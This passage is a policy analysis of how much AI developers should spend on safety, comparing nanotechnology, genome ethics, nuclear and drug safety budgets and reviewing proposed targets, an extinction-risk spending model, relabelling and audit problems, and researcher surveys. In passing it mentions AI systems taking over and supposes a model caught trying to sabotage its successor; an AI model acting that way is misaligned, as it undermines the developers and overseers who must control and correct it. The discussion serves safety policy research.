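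The official total also missed relevant work. The NIH's research on using nanoparticles to deliver drugs produced information about the particles' toxicity, but the NIH reported it as medical research. Between 2004 and 2007, the FDA used its operating funds to pay for 15 studies of possible health risks, and none of them appeared in the total. GAO did not estimate the cost of the missing research, so the true share could have been higher or lower than 3%.

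The White House science office generally agreed with the findings and said it would review how agencies followed the existing guidance. GAO found in its 2012 audit that agencies still lacked detailed instructions. This time, 43 of 236 projects, worth about $15 million, were not clearly about risk. NSF officials said they had counted projects with some relevance to safety, although the official definition required safety to be the main purpose.

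Subtracting the doubtful projects lowers the share from about 2.9% to 2.4% in 2006 and from 4.7% to 4.0% in 2010. The share still rises by about the same factor because the doubtful projects made up 17 to 18% of the money counted in both years. Nanotechnology's official count was also cleaner than a keyword search for AI safety and ethics papers, which can return nearly as many irrelevant papers as relevant ones.

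### Nuclear power and drug development

Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and medicines require companies to show that a product is safe before it goes into use, so much of the safety spending is part of the product's cost. For example, a nuclear plant's containment building exists to hold in radiation after an accident, but the plant could not get a licence without it. Counting the building as safety rather than construction could change the plant's safety share by several percentage points.

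Spending on clinical trials is even harder to divide, because doctors use the same patients to find out whether a drug works and whether it causes harm. Suppose a company spends $100 million developing a drug, including $60 million on trials, and $8 million of that $60 million pays for staff who track side effects. Its safety share is 8% if only the spending on those staff counts as safety, and 60% if all the trial spending does. In its 2012 audit, GAO could not tell how much some studies of nanotechnology-based drugs dealt with safety and how much with effectiveness.

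EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* estimates that nuclear safety spending rose from about 1% of "capabilities" spending in 1945–1955 to about 20% after the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979. It estimates that safety makes up 15 to 25% of research and development for drugs, compared with 1 to 3% for AI.

Both comparisons are weak. EA Crux Project gives no source for the nuclear or drug figures and does not define what they include. The nuclear series mixes weapons with power stations, listing a nuclear test ban treaty alongside reactor standards as achievements of safety work. Including weapons budgets makes the series a poor base for judging how much power companies spent on reactor safety.

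The AI figure in the drug comparison is also questionable. EA Crux Project gives 1 to 3% for AI, but it estimates AI safety spending at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year and capabilities investment at over $100 billion, which makes safety at most about 1.2% of the total. The 1 to 3% must therefore have another basis, and it matches the widely quoted estimate of safety's share of AI publications. If it came from that estimate, the comparison is between a share of drug companies' money and a share of AI papers.

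It is still plausible that regulated industries spend a larger share on safety than AI companies do, since they can't sell a product until it meets the regulator's standard. The best AI figures for comparison are Anthropic's 6% of research computing and the cost of OpenAI's new monitoring. The monitoring is closer to the built-in safety of a regulated industry. A proper comparison would add up safety research, testing before release, training models to refuse dangerous requests, misuse filters and monitoring, but neither figure includes all of these.

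A drug regulator sets a standard and companies spend whatever it takes to meet it, while a budget set-aside fixes the spending but does not determine what it will achieve. The nanotechnology programme had neither a standard nor a set-aside. GAO found in 2012 that the programme's safety strategy lacked performance targets and sufficient estimates of what the necessary research would cost, so nobody could tell whether 5% was too much or too little.

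### The debate over fixed set-asides

Critics of the genome set-aside had different objections. Some scientists on the project doubted that studying the project's consequences was a good use of research money. Participants and outside observers called the set-aside an "unavoidable political tax" that Watson accepted to get on with the science. Lori Andrews, a law professor who later led the programme's advisory group, reported that Watson said he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". The remark is second-hand, and Andrews fell out with the programme's managers, but it is consistent with the view that the set-aside was a political tax.

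Andrews resigned as chair in February 1996. Francis Collins, Watson's successor, had vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics, and Andrews accused the institute of interfering with the group's budget and position statements. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions but said its autonomy was limited because it was not a free-standing commission. The remaining members resigned after an outside review that year. The grants continued, but later advisory groups mainly reviewed the programme's research and suggested priorities.

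The sociologist Troy Duster, who briefly replaced Andrews, thought it absurd to spend 95% on the science and 5% on the consequences when tests could reveal diseases that doctors could not treat. He suggested an equal split ("What about 50:50?"), but neither his figure nor the 5% was based on a calculation.

Another complaint was that a separate budget kept ethics apart from the science. In 2000 a review group found that some scientists were indifferent or hostile to the ethics research, and in 2005 the institute's advisers still listed closer integration with genome research as an unmet challenge. Spending in 2023 gives the complaint some support, since ethics studies embedded in larger genomics projects received about $0.7 million, or 3% of the set-aside.

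This complaint is in tension with the one about independence. Ethicists who work inside a genomics project can raise problems while the scientists still have time to change course, but they depend on those scientists' goodwill. An outside commission is freer to criticise but may learn of problems too late. In 1992 a House committee recommended creating such a commission and paying for it with part of the ethics money, because it thought the existing programmes mainly supported academic research.

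Defenders reply that an open grants programme near the science has advantages over a commission. Any American scholar can compete for the money, and the work continues instead of ending with a report. Dolan and colleagues argue that before the programme began, there was almost no literature to help people think through the social effects of a new technology. They would still prefer agencies outside the NIH to make national science policy, and they want the programme to be clear about who should turn its research into policy.

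Bioethicists worried early on that the Human Genome Project's ethics set-aside would draw colleagues away from more pressing questions in medicine and make those who accepted the money less willing to criticise the project. AI companies that fund outside safety research could create the same conflict of interest.

A fixed share also gives agencies a reason to relabel other work as safety. Nanotechnology agencies counted water filters as safety even without a quota. A 5% requirement would have given them a stronger motive to count such projects and less reason to correct the figures afterwards.

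Nanotechnology also provides the best argument for a set-aside. With no legal minimum, safety's share roughly halved between 2010 and 2024, and the 2026 request would have halved it again. A 5% minimum would have raised that request from $15.5 million to about $72 million. Genome ethics kept its 5% through three decades and several changes of leadership, but it rarely seems to have received much more. Its share stayed within half a percentage point of the minimum from 2018 to 2021, so the minimum may have limited the programme's funding as well as protected it.

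## Proposed targets for safety's share

Proposed targets for AI safety range from a tenth to a third of AI developers' money, far above the 5% that Congress reserved for genome ethics. Their proponents usually explain why safety needs more than it gets but seldom justify the specific amount.

### From a tenth to a third

Bengio and colleagues asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Besides safety's low share of publications, they gave three main reasons: more computing power makes AI systems more capable but won't by itself make them safe, some safety problems may need breakthroughs that nobody can schedule, and preparing too late would do far more harm than preparing too early.

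None of this explains why the share should be one third rather than a quarter or a half. The proposal describes the share as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", although the remaining two thirds would be twice as large. According to The Logic, Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for a ratio as high as one to one.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, also asked leading developers to commit a third of their AI research and development spending to safety (IDAIS, 2023). They asked governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

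Two prominent figures in Chinese AI proposed smaller shares in November 2023, according to Sixth Tone. The investor Kai-Fu Lee proposed devoting at least a fifth of researchers to safety, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University proposed 10% of capital. Yicai reported that Zhang also told a Beijing forum that AI developers should spend 10% of their funds on studying risk. Zhang co-wrote the paper by Bengio and colleagues, which suggests that even its supporters don't treat one third as a precise figure.

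Hinton separately told CBS News that AI companies should give safety research "like a third" of their computing power. That is more demanding than a third of research budgets, because companies also use computing power to serve customers. In Dean and Larsen's example of an invented company, research takes 68% of computing power, so a third of the total would be almost half of research computing. CBS News asked the AI companies it had mentioned for their current share, and none gave a number. Anthropic later estimated its share for one week at 6% of research computing, far below either target.

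The proposals from 2026 are more detailed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. The safety minimum would start at about 5% and rise once regulators had learned to enforce it. The main purpose is to slow AI development, and most of the slowdown would come from the customer minimum.

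Dean and Larsen propose a cap on capabilities research instead of a minimum for safety. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid automation of AI research by about a year, which they think is probably too little to prevent AI systems from taking over. In their illustration of a less strict cut, non-capabilities research rises from 4% of computing power to 11%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%, so a cap doesn't guarantee that safety gets most of the computing power it frees.

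*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum post by ptd (2026), ties its target to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The 25% is the midpoint of the 20 to 30% of capital costs that, according to ptd, nuclear plants often spend on safety. That spending includes equipment built into the plant, so it is a weak guide to how much research AI needs. The threshold of 205 comes from comparing the worst nuclear disaster, which did about $700 billion of damage, with a 2026 hack that did $3 billion to $6 billion, when the strongest public model scored 169. If danger doubles every five points, as ptd assumes, AI would match the nuclear disaster about 36 points later. ptd calls this calculation heavily simplified.

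| Proposal | Target | Share of what | Who would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | one third | AI research and development spending | companies and governments |
| Bengio and colleagues | at least one third | AI research and development budgets | companies and public funders |
| Lee, in Sixth Tone | at least one fifth | researchers | AI developers |
| Zhang, in Sixth Tone | 10% | capital | AI developers |
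| Hinton, on CBS News | about one third | computing power | companies |
| AI Futures Project | 25%, starting near 5% | computing power | companies, under a government rule |
| ptd | 25%, then rising | computing power | companies, perhaps under government pressure |

Some policy groups avoid setting a fixed share for safety. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes moving resources towards safety research or wider use of existing AI only if automated AI research crosses a risk threshold.

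### How much spending would the risk justify?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the danger instead of the size of the AI industry. In the model, people choose how much income to give up now to lower a one-time risk of extinction. At the best level of spending:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here *s* is the fraction of national income spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the size of the risk. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of yearly consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and yearly consumption is about $56,000 per person, V is about 180.

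Jones first tries deliberately low numbers. If η is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so *s* is about 1.8% of GDP.

The full model lets effectiveness decline as spending rises. The baseline assumes a 1% risk arriving in ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With these numbers, Jones finds it optimal to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows the result when one input changes at a time.

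| Input | Baseline | Best yearly spending with a lower value | With a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the risk | 1% | 8.3% of GDP (risk of 0.5%) | 23.2% (risk of 2%) |
| Part of the risk that spending could remove | 50% | 5.9% (20%) | 20.8% (80%) |
| Part of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 7.2% (20%) | 12.5% (80%) |
| Value of a life | $10 million | 8.3% ($5 million) | 20.2% ($15 million) |
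| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 16.9% (5 years) | 10.2% (20 years) |

The model multiplies the size of the risk, the share that can be removed and the value of a life, so halving any of them has the same effect. Government agencies broadly agree on the value of a life, but estimates of AI risk can differ by a factor of ten or more, so the size of the removable risk matters most. If it were a fifth of the baseline, the optimal spending in the model would be zero. The role of effectiveness is less obvious, because very effective spending takes less money to remove the same risk.

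Jones also tested 10 million combinations of inputs. The average recommended spending was 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. These figures exclude the value of future generations, and including one generation raises the baseline result to 29.5%.

The baseline result fails a simple check, though. At $10 million per life, removing a 0.5% risk of death is worth $50,000 per person. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, and it would remove only two thirds of that risk. The equation appears to include the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one year.

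If the cost covers all ten years, optimal spending at Jones's baseline falls to zero, and the quick estimate falls from 1.8% of GDP to about 0.2%. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds roughly 2.4%, with the other inputs unchanged. At a 5% risk, optimal spending in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If those estimates are about right, the corrected model still justifies very large spending, but it doesn't at a 1% risk.

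Even the corrected model can't show whether the spending would reduce the risk of extinction. Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces that risk, and Jones assumed the range for its effectiveness. The more general argument for spending more doesn't depend on this model. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even without giving special weight to future people.

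### A fixed amount of work or a fixed share

Jones's figure is a share of national income, so it would stay the same if AI companies doubled their research budgets without changing the risk, while a target of one-third of those budgets would double safety spending. Which target is better depends on whether safety problems grow with the industry.

Suppose solving alignment takes 10,000 researcher-years. A thousand researchers would need ten years, whether the rest of the field had 100,000 people or a million. Suppose instead that each new advanced model needs 50 people to test it. Twenty models a year would need 1,000 people and 60 would need 3,000, so a safety workforce that stayed the same size would fall behind.

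Safety includes both kinds of work, and some that falls between them:

- *Basic research.* Bengio and colleagues list several problems that need breakthroughs, such as overseeing systems that can produce false but convincing answers. Developers could reuse a general solution in every later system, so the absolute amount of work matters most.
- *Interpretability.* Researchers can reuse a good method, but larger models are more complex to interpret, and someone has to apply the method to each one. Both the amount and the share matter.
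- *Testing and safety cases.* A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system's risks are acceptable. This work recurs with every system. It grows with the number of systems and what they can do, though, and a model that costs ten times as much to train may not need ten times as much testing.
- *Monitoring.* Checking what AI systems do while people use them takes more computing power as use grows. A share suits this work well, but it should be a share of the computing power that runs the models, not of the research budget.

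A single percentage of research spending is therefore most useful as a target for safety work that has to keep up with new systems. For basic research, a target number of capable people or funded projects would make more sense.

Even if the amount of safety work is fixed, the number of researchers needed depends on the deadline. If dangerous systems will arrive in five years instead of ten, the 10,000 years of work will take 2,000 researchers instead of 1,000. Slowing capabilities research would help as much as hiring, because it would give the same researchers more time to finish.

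Unlike the fixed-amount example, Gan's economic model assumes that the pace of learning from basic safety research depends on safety's share of computing power, not the amount. The company's total computing power doubles in six months, so a 5% share then provides twice as much, but learning doesn't speed up. That could be realistic if safety researchers have to run their experiments on ever larger models, but it would be wrong for theoretical work that needs little computing power.

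Gan also asks where the extra computing power for safety should come from, which a simple target doesn't specify. The company in Gan's model starts with 50% of its computing power going to capabilities research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Taking 20 percentage points from capabilities research would slow that research by about 23%, while taking them from customers would leave its pace unchanged. Taking computing power from customers is the better choice if they can quickly use what is freed when capabilities research ends. If they can't, some should come from capabilities research too.

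In Gan's baseline scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety, especially early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. These probabilities follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts. The advantage of acting early applies more generally, because knowledge gained early makes every later system safer. This is an argument against targets that start low and rise with capability, unless the delay is needed to make the rule enforceable.

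### Relabelling and influence

The most common objection to a target is that companies would meet it by relabelling existing work. Relabelling has already happened without a target in nanotechnology, and perhaps in AI papers. As a remedy, AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from work whose computing power counts towards the safety minimum. A company that used this computing power for capabilities research would pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful. Auditors could approve exceptions to the publication requirement.

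Starting at 5% limits the damage if companies spend all of it on capabilities while regulators adjust the rules. AI Futures Project also assumes that safety spending would advance capabilities somewhat even if the system worked. Its projections treat the 25% for safety as advancing capabilities as much as another 5% spent on them directly, which would double the effective amount of capabilities research.

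Another answer is to limit capabilities work, defined broadly. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that companies can't avoid by reframing their projects, even if it also covers some harmless work. But such a broad definition could discourage safety research that happens to make models more useful.

Both approaches need reliable data. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan to slow AI by restricting research needs regular reports on computing power, checked by outside auditors. Dean and Larsen think strong audits could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of total computing power, auditors could easily tell a 25% safety share from none, but not a 5% share.

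A second objection is that safety researchers' influence matters more than their number. A company could give safety a third of its budget and still release a model that its safety team thought was dangerous. For this reason, AI Futures Project would eventually prefer a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with outside assessors judging whether each company stays below it. A company that caught a model trying to sabotage its successor would then have a strong reason to withdraw that model, whatever the company's safety budget. Keeping safety's share constant also gains most of its extra time while systems are still fairly weak, when AI Futures Project thinks extra time is worth least.

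Defenders of shares can reply that estimates of existential risk are subjective and harder to check than computing power. Companies would pressure assessors for favourable results, and a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. A limit on near-term risk might also do little for research that takes years to produce results, whereas a minimum share would fund it.

Budget targets and safety rules work better together, because a target would give researchers the means to find problems and the rules would make companies act on what they found. Bengio and colleagues combined their one-third target with safety cases, outside audits and commitments to take specific measures if a system showed dangerous abilities.

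### What AI researchers want

The share of surveyed AI researchers who want society to give safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and reached 70% in October 2023.

The 2023 figure comes from 1,329 people who answered this question in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The survey gave a fairly broad list of examples of safety research, including interpretability, long-term existential risk and policy research. Half of the respondents also saw an example about reducing bias, which made no significant difference to their answers.

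Respondents gave more qualified support to work on alignment specifically. When the survey described the problem of advanced AI doing what people ask for instead of what they want, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other AI problems. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

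*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found even less concern about extreme risks. It analysed 4,260 responses from a mid-2024 survey that asked people to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for other misuse and 9% for misinformation. About 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

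O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the earlier survey for asking researchers to put probabilities on human extinction, which they think hides the variety of researchers' views. The 3% from their own question doesn't measure support for alignment research, because someone whose greatest worry is misinformation may still want much more of it.

The two surveys are compatible if many researchers want more safety research, broadly defined, but don't consider loss of control their top concern. That would favor a broad target like the one from Bengio and colleagues, which includes ethical use, over a target for alignment alone. Response rates were low, at 15% in the 2023 survey and under 8% in the 2024 one, so the results could be skewed if people with strong views were more likely to answer.

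Respondents to the priority question also said only whether safety should get more than it had at the time, not what percentage it should get. A researcher who wanted 4% and one who wanted a third would have given the same answer. Safety's share of papers at the leading conferences has risen steeply since 2023, so some of the 70% may already have the increase they wanted.
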